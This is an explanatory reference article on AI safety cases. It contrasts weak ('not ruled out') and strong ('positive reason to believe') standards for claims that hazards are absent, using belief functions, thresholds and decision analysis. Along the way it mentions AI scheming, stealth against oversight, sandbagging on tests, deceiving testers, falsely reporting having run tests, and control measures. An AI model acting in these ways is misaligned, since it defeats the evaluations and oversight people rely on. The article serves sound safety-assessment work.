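# Weak and strong plausibility standards for the absence of hazards in AI safety cases

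## Safety cases and the two meanings of plausible

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers developed the method in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, and AI researchers, developers and governments are now adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Much of an AI safety case consists of absence claims, which are claims that a hazard does not exist in the system or stays below a stated level. A hazard is a property or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. For example, a developer may claim that a model cannot plan a serious cyber-attack, or that it does not deceive its testers.

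Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models lacked the abilities they would need for scheming, which is an AI system's hidden pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The company gave its models tasks that require two such abilities, stealth (getting round oversight unnoticed) and situational awareness (knowing one's own circumstances and acting on that knowledge), and the models did not reliably complete them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) then examined how strongly those failures supported the claim of inability. It tested whether the evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and found that the results gave only weak support to the claim that the models lack these abilities to a degree that matters in deployment.

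A developer and a reviewer can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability. The developer takes the model's failures on the tests as a reason to believe that the ability is absent, while the reviewer takes most or all of them as failures to find it. Who is right depends partly on how good the search was, and also on what standard a claim of absence has to meet. People use "plausible" for two such standards.

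### What a safety case contains

The use of "safety case" in AI goes back mainly to two papers. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as a rationale that a set of AI systems is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specific setting. They require the estimated probability of catastrophe during deployment to be below an acceptable threshold, and offer 0.1% as an example. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) use the broader wording that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". Both definitions build on an older one from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also adopts. It requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

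Dissatisfaction with rules shaped the safety case method. Buhl and colleagues recount that assurance in older industries used to mean following set rules of product design. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without ever thinking comprehensively about whether its own plant was safe. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the information adds up to an acceptable risk, so a record of good practice or a set of test reports is not enough. Critics of the method say that it can give a false sense of assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

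A safety case starts with a main claim, which Buhl and colleagues call the objective. In their illustrative sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million. No experiment can test a claim like that directly, so the developer breaks it down into smaller claims. Clymer and colleagues suggest specific ones, such as that the system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will not leave the server. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the smaller claims are that the system does not cross certain capability "red lines". Most of these smaller claims are absence claims, and the main claim is only as well supported as they are.

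The base of a safety case is its evidence, such as test results, reports from red teams (people who try to make the system fail or do harm), consultations with experts, and forecasts of how far later improvements could raise the system's abilities. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim, and it is the part that writers most easily leave out. For example, if the evidence is that a model failed twelve tasks and the claim is that it cannot do a particular harm, the writer has to argue that anything able to do that harm would have passed at least some of the tasks.

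The case also has a scope, the conditions under which it holds. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that developers build around a model to make it more useful), and for a stated amount of further training. Once a system exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example from an argument that borrows part of DeepMind's scheming case. The argument assumed that every path from scheming to harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, but a system might do harm openly. Evidence that a model is bad at hiding doesn't rule out that path, even if the tests are sound, so the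 defeater applies to the inference rather than the evidence. The same analysis examined four simplifying assumptions from DeepMind's case, including the use of human stealth as a stand-in for AI stealth. It found insufficient evidence for three of them when it applied them to the case of a company it calls RobotCorp.

### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four types, and their labels are still used. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is incapable of causing the harm in any realistic setting, even unmonitored and with plenty of computing power. In the standard version, a red team first works out how the system, or a person using it, might cause the harm if nothing prevented it. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are easier or safer than the harmful plans but chosen so that a system that fails them could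 not carry out those plans either. Developers fine-tune the system on these tasks, giving it extra training aimed at passing them, and it still fails.

Developers must still show that the fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability exists, that the system will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment, and that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI systems themselves. Clymer and colleagues expect the last of these to be hard to show, because no red team will think of everything and outsiders may build better scaffolding than the team did.

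Control arguments have the same structure with one addition. The developer concedes that the system might do the harm if it were unrestricted and argues that specific measures prevent it. For example, a model might be able to develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had free use of the internet, but monitoring stops it before it can. The developer conservatively assumes that some of the models and users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and the red team must show that these strategies fail against the measures.

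In a trustworthiness argument, the developer grants that the system could cause the harm but argues that it will not, because it robustly behaves as intended. The developer supports this with reliable evaluations of the system's behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances and an argument that the behaviour will continue after release. Clymer and colleagues see two ways that second part could fail. Deployment may differ from testing, as when millions of users put more effort into breaking the safeguards than the testers did. Or an input that triggers catastrophic behaviour may be too rare for testers to find but common enough to occur in use.

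*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes one route to such an argument. During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and the systems receive rewards based on the judgement. If the set-up favours honesty, the systems could acquire honesty as a trait. The developer must then show that they have acquired it.

Deference arguments rely on the judgement of other AI systems. If AI advisors judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers, and consistently give their best judgement, evaluators could treat their verdict on a new system much as regulators treat a human expert's opinion. Evaluators would first need a trustworthiness argument for the advisors.

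Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the types in this order as systems grow more powerful. When AISI began its work on safety cases, it similarly said that capability tests were enough for the models it was then considering, because they lacked the capabilities behind certain severe risks, but that much more capable models might need other arguments. However, the later types are not ready-made replacements. Clymer and colleagues graded sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would hold up for very powerful systems, and none earned full marks on all three.

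### Capability and tendency

The four types differ in what kind of absence they require. A capability is what a system can do when it is made to try, while a tendency, which many AI researchers call a "propensity", is what it does, or would do, when it is free to choose. For example, a locksmith has the capability to open a neighbour's front door but not the tendency to do it.

| Argument type | The absence claim at its core | What it concerns |
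|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting | Capability |
| Control | Neither the system nor its users can get past the control measures and cause the harm | Capability, within a given set-up |
| Trustworthiness | The system would not cause the harm, although it could | Tendency |
| Deference | The AI advisors neither misjudge the system's safety nor mislead people about it | Both, in the advisors |

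The name of a hazard often doesn't make clear whether it refers to a capability or a tendency. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of an AI system. Autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without human help, reads most naturally as a capability. Reward hacking, in which a system games the measure meant to track good performance, looks more like a tendency. Strategic deception could be either, so a safety case that reports only "no strategic deception" leaves it unclear whether the model is unable to deceive or disinclined to.

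The difference between capabilities and tendencies matters because they require different kinds of test. To find out whether a model can do something, testers can use training, tools, hints and repeated attempts, and the harder they try without success, the stronger the evidence that it cannot. Trying harder does not help them test for a tendency. Testers who order a model to deceive learn whether it can, but very little about whether it would. What the model would do may also depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. Sandbagging, a system's deliberate underperformance on a test, is a tendency that makes the evidence about capabilities unreliable where it occurs.

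### Weak and strong plausibility

In everyday speech, calling something plausible can mean that it is fairly likely, or only that nothing obvious speaks against it. *What does it mean to be «plausible»?* (2024), an article on legal evidence, finds no helpful definition in that field's international literature. It uses the word to mean having some reason for a belief without being certain of it, and raises the question of whether that means a probability of around 50% or well above it.

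The distinction between a weak and a strong standard is attributed to Bennett, but the definitions here are in this reference's own words. A claim has weak plausibility when the available evidence does not rule it out, meaning that the evidence is not strong enough to bring the claim's probability below a level fixed in advance. A claim has strong plausibility when there is positive reason to believe it.

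Suppose somebody finds a wild mushroom that nobody has shown to be poisonous. The claim "this mushroom is free of poison" has weak plausibility, and it would have just as much if nobody had ever examined such a mushroom. If an experienced forager then examines the cap, gills and spore print and identifies it as a species that people have eaten for generations, the claim has strong plausibility. It is still not certain, since foragers make mistakes and some edible species have poisonous lookalikes, but there is now evidence to support it.

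In an intermediate case, a friend ate a slice of the mushroom an hour ago and feels well. Whether that is a reason to believe the mushroom harmless depends on the poison it might contain. Some mushroom poisons take many hours to produce symptoms, so the friend would feel well after an hour even if one were present. But the friend's health is good evidence against a poison that acts within minutes. The difference is in detection power, the probability that a test reveals a hazard if the hazard is present.

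Many tests of AI systems find no sign of danger. AISI expects safety cases to draw on such results, but only trusts them when there are positive arguments that the search was reliable, for example that the red team had good incentives and enough skill. With those arguments, an empty search can be a positive reason to believe the hazard is absent, and so can count towards strong plausibility. Without them, the claim that the hazard is absent is not ruled out, but it gains little support.

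Under the weak standard, the claim that a hazard is absent and the claim that it is present can both be plausible at once, and before anyone has run a test, they usually are. The standard also rewards not looking for hazards, because a claim that nobody has tried to refute survives easily. Clymer and colleagues recommend that institutions review "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. This practice gives the weak standard some content, because an absence claim must then survive a determined attempt to refute it. Even so, Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as starting from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Showing only that a hazard's absence has not been ruled out does little to overcome that assumption.

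Other work draws similar distinctions. *Strong & Weak Methods* (2013), a paper on how expert systems should handle uncertainty, separates the possible from the plausible. A statement can be possible even if we don't know whether its necessary conditions hold. To be plausible, it must be possible and must also have an argument in its favour, or stronger arguments for it than against. This is close to the strong standard, but the paper allows an argument alone to make a claim plausible, without evidence and even against some evidence, whereas a safety case needs evidence as well. There are also formal versions of the distinction. In one of them, which CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* explains for policymakers, "Plausibility" measures only what the evidence has not ruled out.

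This reference applies "plausible" to the absence of a hazard, whereas Uuk and colleagues apply it to the hazard itself and grade it by the quality of the studies behind it. When they call loss of control "weakly plausible", they mean that there is evidence for the danger but it has serious limitations, mostly because the experiments were too artificial to settle what would happen in real use. They say that the label is not a probability and does not mean that the risk is unlikely. Their label means more than "not ruled out", since it reports some evidence for the hazard. A developer who copied the phrase into a safety case to describe how safe the system is would be presenting that evidence as reassurance that the hazard is absent.

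## Writing the absence claim so that its standard can be checked

When a developer reports "no evidence of deception" in a model, readers may take it to mean that nobody has caught the model deceiving anyone, that the tests give good reason to think the model is honest, or that deception has been ruled out. These claims need different amounts of evidence. A writer can distinguish them by asking whether the evidence supports or rules out the hazard, and whether it supports or rules out the hazard's absence.

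### Four statements that are easy to confuse

Suppose the hazard is that a model can carry out a certain cyber-attack without human help.

| Statement | What makes it true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The absence is not ruled out | No evidence has brought the probability of the absence below the level fixed in advance | Nobody has seen the model complete the attack |
| There is positive reason to believe the absence | Some evidence makes the absence more likely | The model failed several easier tasks that the attack requires |
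| The hazard is not ruled out | No evidence has brought the probability of the hazard below the level fixed in advance | Testers never gave the model the tools that real attackers use |
| There is positive reason to believe the hazard | Some evidence makes the hazard more likely | The model completed one difficult stage of the attack |

The weak standard is met if the hazard's absence has not been ruled out, while the strong standard requires positive reason to believe the hazard is absent. All four statements can be true of the same model at the same time, and the examples in the table could come from a single test report.

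There can be positive reason to believe both a claim and its opposite, because evidence often conflicts. For autonomous replication, Uuk and colleagues found two studies that pointed in opposite directions, so they rated the property "speculative". Evidence can also be too poor to give much support to either side. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research on scheming was not rigorous enough to allow strong claims either way about whether current systems could do it. If that is right, a developer who wrote at the time that scheming was not established and a critic who wrote that its absence was not established would both have been correct.

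The evidence cannot rule out both the hazard and its absence, because their probabilities add up to 100% and cannot both be below a threshold such as 1% or 5%.

Ruling out a hazard takes much stronger evidence than having some positive reason to believe it is absent. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds and counts the hazard as ruled out only if its probability is below 1%. A set of tests then fails to find the hazard, which raises the probability of absence to 80%. That is a positive reason to believe the hazard is absent, but its probability is still 20%, twenty times the threshold. Evidence that ruled out the hazard would have to raise the probability of absence above 99%, so it would also be a positive reason to believe the hazard is absent.

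The strong standard thus covers everything from evidence that only slightly favors the absence of a hazard to evidence that is nearly conclusive. A developer who claims "positive reason to believe" that a hazard is absent also has to say how strong that reason is.

### Belief functions

The four statements can be written formally in the theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. In ordinary probability theory, a person who gives the absence of a hazard a 30% probability must give its presence 70%. Belief functions allow a third share, assigned to neither presence nor absence because the evidence does not bear on the question.

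Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known to lack one. The gap between the two numbers comes from the three unseen sides. If asked for a single probability, the person might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen.

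For a hazard, let A be the claim that it is absent. Bel(A), the belief in A, is the share of the evidence that supports A. The plausibility of A is what remains after subtracting the support for the opposite:

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Plausibility in this sense corresponds to the weak standard and belief to the strong one.

Suppose a reviewer has two independent reports on whether a model can copy itself to an outside server. A red team says it cannot, and the reviewer thinks there is a one in three chance that the team's search was reliable. A former employee says it can, and the reviewer thinks there is a one in seven chance that this report is reliable. An unreliable report is not evidence either way. In Lohn's example, a courtroom witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, and the remaining 20% is not evidence that the suspect is innocent.

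The two reports cannot both be reliable, since they contradict each other. That leaves three possibilities:

- Only the red team is reliable: 1/3 × 6/7 = 6/21.
- Only the employee is reliable: 2/3 × 1/7 = 2/21.
- Neither is reliable: 2/3 × 6/7 = 12/21.

Dempster's rule for combining evidence drops the impossible case, which had a share of 1/21, and rescales the others to add up to one. The result is 0.3 for absent, 0.1 for present and 0.6 uncommitted. The absence therefore has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The hazard has a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.7.

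A developer could truthfully report that the absence of self-copying is "90% plausible" even though less than a third of the evidence supports the absence and self-copying is 70% plausible in the same sense. Most readers would find the 90% figure reassuring.

With no evidence, the whole share is uncommitted, so the absence and the hazard each have a plausibility of 1, the highest possible value, and a belief of 0. Meeting the weak standard alone therefore shows almost nothing. From this starting point, no test can raise the plausibility of the absence, and any test that finds a sign of danger lowers it.

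### What a single probability hides

A simpler option is to give the absence one probability and accept the claim if that probability reaches a threshold. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) puts its claims in this form. Two of them are that the AI system has a low probability of being able to scheme, and that an unacceptable outcome has a low probability given that the system will scheme. Once "low" is given a number, claims like these fit easily into a calculation of overall risk.

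A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it, however. Lohn converts the shares into a probability by leaving out the uncommitted part, so that the probability of absence is the share for absence divided by the shares for absence and presence together. In the self-copying example that gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Other bodies of evidence give the same result:

| Absent / present / uncommitted | Belief in absence | Plausibility of absence | Probability of absence |
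|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 / 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.003 / 0.001 / 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.999 | 0.75 |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 | 1 | No value |

From the top row to the bottom, the evidence falls to zero and the plausibility of the absence rises. The probability stays at 0.75 until the last row, where it is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the first three rows, even though the third has hardly any evidence.

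The conversion is also a convention. If we instead split the uncommitted share evenly between absence and presence, the claim in the self-copying example would get 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and miss the threshold.

Lohn warns that the belief and plausibility values in belief functions are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, particularly when they come from combining conflicting sources. The result can also depend heavily on the rule of combination. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and assign all their remaining belief to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule gives the catastrophe a plausibility of about 0.04. Yager's rule, which adds the conflict between the experts to the uncommitted share, gives 0.32. A safety case that uses belief functions therefore has to state which rule it uses and why its sources count as independent.

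Writers probably don't need the formal apparatus for most absence claims. Lohn advises continuing to ask for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. For an absence claim, a reviewer could tell from the answers which row of the table the case is in.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about cyber-attacks. This method distinguishes deductive steps, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are, from inductive steps, in which the premises only make the conclusion probable or credible. The step from test results to the claim that an ability is absent is inductive. The case is sound only if every deductive step is valid and every inductive step crosses a threshold the developer defined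 beforehand.

Once a step has crossed its threshold, the rest of the argument assumes the claim is true. This makes a long case manageable, and a developer who has fixed the threshold in advance cannot lower it after seeing disappointing results. But a claim at 95.1% then counts the same as one at 99.9%, and the argument proceeds without the remaining doubt in either. Assurance 2.0 also lets practitioners choose the threshold, which should depend mainly on what is at stake.

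A claim may be highly probable even if the evidence adds little support. If experts already thought it 95% likely that a small model could not design a pathogen, and a test raised their estimate to 96%, the claim would pass a 95% threshold although the test had contributed only one percentage point. To detect this, Barrett and colleagues compare the probability of the claim before and after the evidence. Their measures include the difference between the two probabilities and the logarithm of their ratio. A test that raises experts' estimate from 50% to 80% scores 0.3 on the difference, compared with 0.01 for the pathogen test, although the final probability is lower. Since the strong standard requires positive reason to believe the claim, a writer should report the change in probability as well as the final probability.

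A claim may also contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun, and past forecasts of this kind were right 95% of the time. The 95% describes the forecasting, not the weather. Similarly, a developer might claim that a model gives false reports in fewer than one task in a thousand, and have 90% confidence in that claim. The developer can often trade the strength of the claim against confidence in it. The claim that the model never gives false reports is stronger, but the evidence will support it less well.

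Confidence figures need a source, and expert judgement varies. Barrett and colleagues tested a panel of 50 instances of a language model, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst and giving estimates over several rounds. The panel considered eight defeaters to a published cyber safety case. It put seven of them at between 62% and 73% likely to hold, and the eighth, that models scheme and get round fine-tuning, at 19%. The estimates varied by only a few percentage points over ten runs, so the procedure is repeatable. But instances of one model may share the same mistakes, so close agreement among them is weak evidence of accuracy.

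Practitioners tend to distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods, and one had a positive view. Even the developers of Assurance 2.0 say that the absolute values their method produces for higher-level claims have little significance, and they recommend using them to compare arguments and find weak points. A threshold is still useful because it commits the AI developer to a standard that reviewers can dispute, even if nobody can measure to the nearest percentage point whether the case meets it.

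### How absence claims combine

A safety case usually depends on more than one absence claim. As *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes, safety engineers commonly list the hazards and then make a separate argument about each one. The main claim then depends on every absence claim being true.

Suppose a safety case claims that ten different hazards are absent, and each claim has a 95% probability of being true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. There is therefore about a 40% chance that at least one of the hazards is present, even though every claim meets a 95% threshold. To have 95% confidence in all ten, the developer would need about 99.5% confidence in each.

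Barrett and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on a small piece of their cyber case, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of attack, revise its safety case and take the system offline, all within seven days. They multiplied illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three parts, and further ones for the assumptions behind them, and got about 20% for the whole claim. To reach 95%, each of the seven components would have needed a probability of about 99.3%, which they considered extremely difficult to achieve for any of them.

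Independence is a strong assumption. A model that sandbagged on one test might sandbag on all ten, and the ten claims would then tend to fail together. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts. Ten doubts of 5% add up to 50%, so the probability that all ten claims are true is at least 50%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this method too, but the lower bound holds however the claims are related. Without knowing how they are related, a reviewer can say only that the probability that all ten are true lies between 50% and 95%.

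Barrett and colleagues point out that each additional claim with any doubt lowers the total, so a thorough case that covers twenty hazards looks worse than a careless one that covers five. The careless case's total leaves out any doubt about the other fifteen. Reviewers should therefore compare totals only between cases that cover the same hazards.

Showing that each of ten claims is not ruled out does not give a probability that all ten are true, and they may not be jointly possible. Suppose we know from a log that a model sent confidential data out through exactly one of ten channels, but not which one. For each channel, the evidence does not rule out that it is clean, and the probability that it is clean may be as high as 90%, but all ten cannot be clean.

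Belief functions do give a figure, but it is easy to misread. If ten hazards each had the values from the self-copying example, with independent evidence for each, the plausibility that all ten are absent would be 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, and the belief would be 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million. If nobody had examined any of the hazards, the plausibility that all ten are absent would be 1.

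Some arguments need only one of several absences. In its scheming safety case, DeepMind argued that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, so the lack of either would be enough to rule it out. If each absence had a 95% probability and the two were independent, the probability of at least one would be 99.75%. That figure depends on harm requiring both abilities and on the two sets of tests not failing for the same reason. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disputed the first assumption, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. It also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which could invalidate both sets of tests at once.

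It is better not to calculate a total when nobody knows how the properties being rated combine. Uuk and colleagues rated eight properties but declined to merge the ratings into an estimate for loss of control, because no validated model describes how the properties work together. A developer who adds up absence claims also needs such a model, just as a critic who adds up hazards does.

### Rewriting a vague claim

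The sentence "we found no evidence of deception" is about the developer's search, and it would be true even if the developer had not searched. In the company Adelard's notation for safety cases, a claim is a statement that someone can assess as true or false, and one example in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* specifies both the system and the phase of operation. So the writer first has to turn the sentence into a statement about the model, such as "the model does not deceive its users". That is still too broad to test. The Alan Turing Institute accepts in its guidance that the main goal of a case will be short and unspecific, and leaves the detail to the claims beneath it. The absence claim should be one of these lower claims, and it needs five things.

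1. The hazard. The claim should say whether it concerns a capability or a tendency. "Deception" also covers many kinds of behaviour. Uuk and colleagues define strategic deception as inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which includes sandbagging as well as misleading a customer. The writer should choose a behaviour that an observer could recognise, for example that a coding assistant tells its user it has run a test when it has not. This is narrower than deception and also catches honest mistakes, so the case should say which other forms of deception it leaves to separate claims.

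2. The level. For a tendency, this is usually a rate, such as one false report in 10,000 tasks. For a capability, it may be a degree of skill or an amount of harm. DeepMind's safety case spoke of "severe harm" without defining it. The external reviewers had to supply a definition of their own before they could proceed, and chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

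3. The setting. The writer has to say whether "the model" includes its scaffolding, memory and tools, who will use it, and who will check its work. DeepMind's case was for "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether that meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

4. The period. The claim needs an end date and a list of changes that would end it sooner, such as further training or new tools. The reviewers also wanted the case to say what observed behaviour would make it invalid, since developers work all the time to improve abilities such as planning, which could also help a model to scheme.

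5. The standard. The writer states whether the claim is that the evidence does not rule out the absence or that there is positive reason to believe it, and gives the threshold. In DeepMind's paper, the abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable", while the main claim in the diagram of the argument was that it "could not" cause severe harm. A reader cannot tell from this how much doubt the developer would accept.

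With these five things in place, the strong version of the claim might read as follows:

> Coding assistant X will falsely report having run a test in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks when the company's own engineers use it with the tools and logging listed in the annex. This claim applies from 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027, or until X is trained further or its tools change. The test results give positive reason to believe the claim, and we are at least 95% confident in it, which meets the threshold we set before testing.

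The weak version would keep the opening sentence and replace the other one:

> Our evidence does not bring the probability of this claim below 5%, the level we set before testing.

To support the strong version, the developer must show that its tests would probably have revealed a higher rate of false reports. The weak version would be true even if, after the tests, there was still a 90% chance that the rate was too high.

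## Choosing which standard to require

A developer can usually write either the weak or the strong version of an absence claim about the same model, and the weak version is easier to defend. Reviewers, customers and regulators therefore need a basis for deciding which version to accept. That decision depends on what happens if the claim is false and what people will do once they accept it.

### Inductive risk

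Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that how strong the evidence for a scientific hypothesis must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. One of Rudner's examples is an absence claim, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. We would want much more confirmation of that than of the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

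Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. In the same way, a developer could report that a hazard is 97% likely to be absent and let the regulator decide whether that is enough.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that scientists make value judgements well before they reach a final probability. Her main example is a set of studies on rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists examined the same liver slides and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer produces more false alarms but misses fewer real cases. People who test AI systems face the same choice whenever a transcript could show either deception or an honest mistake. The developer's 97% depends on how its testers classified such transcripts,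 so the safety case should record those decisions.

The main reason to require the strong standard for severe hazards is that missing a hazard is much worse than raising a false alarm. A developer that wrongly concludes a hazard is present loses time and money, and later tests can correct the mistake. If it wrongly concludes that the hazard is absent, people who never agreed to the risk may be hurt, and it may be too late to correct anything.

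### The probability at which deployment stops being worth it

Suppose a developer can release a coding assistant now or spend six months on further tests. Waiting would cost the developer and its customers $10 million. If the hazard is present, it has a 20% chance of causing a severe harm costing $1 billion. Assume for now that the extra tests would certainly find the hazard and that the developer would then fix it.

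Let p be the probability that the hazard is present, B the cost of waiting, h the chance that the hazard leads to harm, and L the loss if it does. Releasing the assistant now saves B but adds an expected loss of p × h × L. The two are equal when

p = B / (h × L) = $10 million / (0.2 × $1 billion) = 5%.

If the hazard is more than 5% likely, the developer should wait.

This break-even probability depends heavily on how much the harm would cost. It rises to 50% if the harm would cost only $100 million and falls to 0.05% if it would cost $100 billion. It also depends on how good the extra tests are. If they would find the hazard only half the time, waiting prevents only half of the expected loss, and the break-even probability in the original example doubles to 10%.

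The example also shows why the weak standard is a poor basis for release. At a 5% level, it would allow release even if the hazard were 95% likely. Releasing would then save $10 million at an expected cost of $190 million.

Having some positive reason to believe the hazard is absent may not be enough either. If the tests leave a 20% chance of the hazard, releasing the assistant still carries an expected loss of $40 million, four times the cost of waiting. The break-even probability is therefore a natural starting point for deciding how much confidence the strong standard should require.

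All four inputs are uncertain, and putting a price on deaths is contentious. But a reviewer can dispute a stated estimate of harm more easily than an unexplained threshold.

### The burden of proof and the safe uncertainty fallacy

A burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It is practical to place it on the developer because the developer has the model, the training records and the staff who know how to test it. An outsider who suspects a hazard often can't run the experiment that would confirm it.

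Companies that build on somebody else's model have the same problem. They have to argue that their own products are safe, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that frontier developers do not currently supply safety cases for their models as components. If customers had to prove that a hazard was present before anyone took it seriously, a developer could avoid scrutiny by publishing less about its model.

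Developers also have a stake in whether a safety case is accepted. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares them with fossil fuel and drug companies that profited from risks that fell on other people. He adds that the uncertainty about future risks is so large that a group of developers can easily convince themselves they will find a solution in time. This is a reason not to accept a developer's confidence in place of missing evidence, though it doesn't show that any particular safety case is wrong.

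One way to fill such gaps is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that we should go ahead with it. Cowen called existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity or its future) a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine.

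Alexander replies with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, and that would be no reason to relax. We also could not show that the danger was small by listing ninety-nine harmless things the aliens might want and giving each the same 1% chance as an attack. The scenarios on such a list are not equally specific or likely, and anyone could lower the estimated danger further by adding more harmless ones.

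He finds a similar mistake in early statements that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between humans. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was no evidence against human-to-human spread either. It is the same mistake to write "no evidence of deception" in a safety case before anyone has searched for deception.

Alexander would assign a 50% probability to a statement about which we are totally uncertain. Applied to an unexamined hazard in the coding assistant example, that is ten times the break-even probability, so the developer should wait. But the rule can't apply to every hazard someone can name, because fifty independent unexamined hazards would then make disaster nearly certain. Alexander usually starts from base rates, meaning how often something is true of similar cases. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he assumes that it doesn't, because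 most drugs don't.

Bengio asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He argues that the stakes are high and that there is already a compelling basic case that the race to human-level AI could be dangerous. He finds that many of the reassuring arguments he hears are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning. Someone who accepts his logic but rejects his basic case could still ask for less evidence.

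### Arguments for a weaker standard

If a developer needs positive evidence against every hazard that anyone can describe, a critic can block any release by describing another. Cowen also argues that harm is easier to imagine than safety. Anyone can describe a disaster in a sentence, but explaining how a society adapts to a new technology takes a great deal of knowledge, so people become more pessimistic the longer they speculate.

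Developers do need some way to limit the list of hazards. They can require a minimum of support, such as a described mechanism, a result from a similar system or an incident, before giving a hazard its own absence claim. But they shouldn't draw up the list alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* compared its trial safety case with British government guidance on human insiders and found that the case had not considered that an AI might harmfully influence employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems. Both hazards are specific, and people who work on insider threats would have thought of them at once.

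No amount of testing shows that a model will never do something. Some pessimists about AI agree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It reconstructs the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. If nobody can meet a standard, requiring it amounts to a ban.

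A safety case doesn't have to show that a hazard will never occur. Tests can support a narrower negative claim, limited to a stated rate, setting and period. The objection that a negative can't be proven is stronger for hazards that might stay hidden during tests, especially scheming. A developer may be unable to meet the strong standard for these hazards, but that doesn't make them less likely. It is a reason to add controls and claim the absence of failures in those controls instead.

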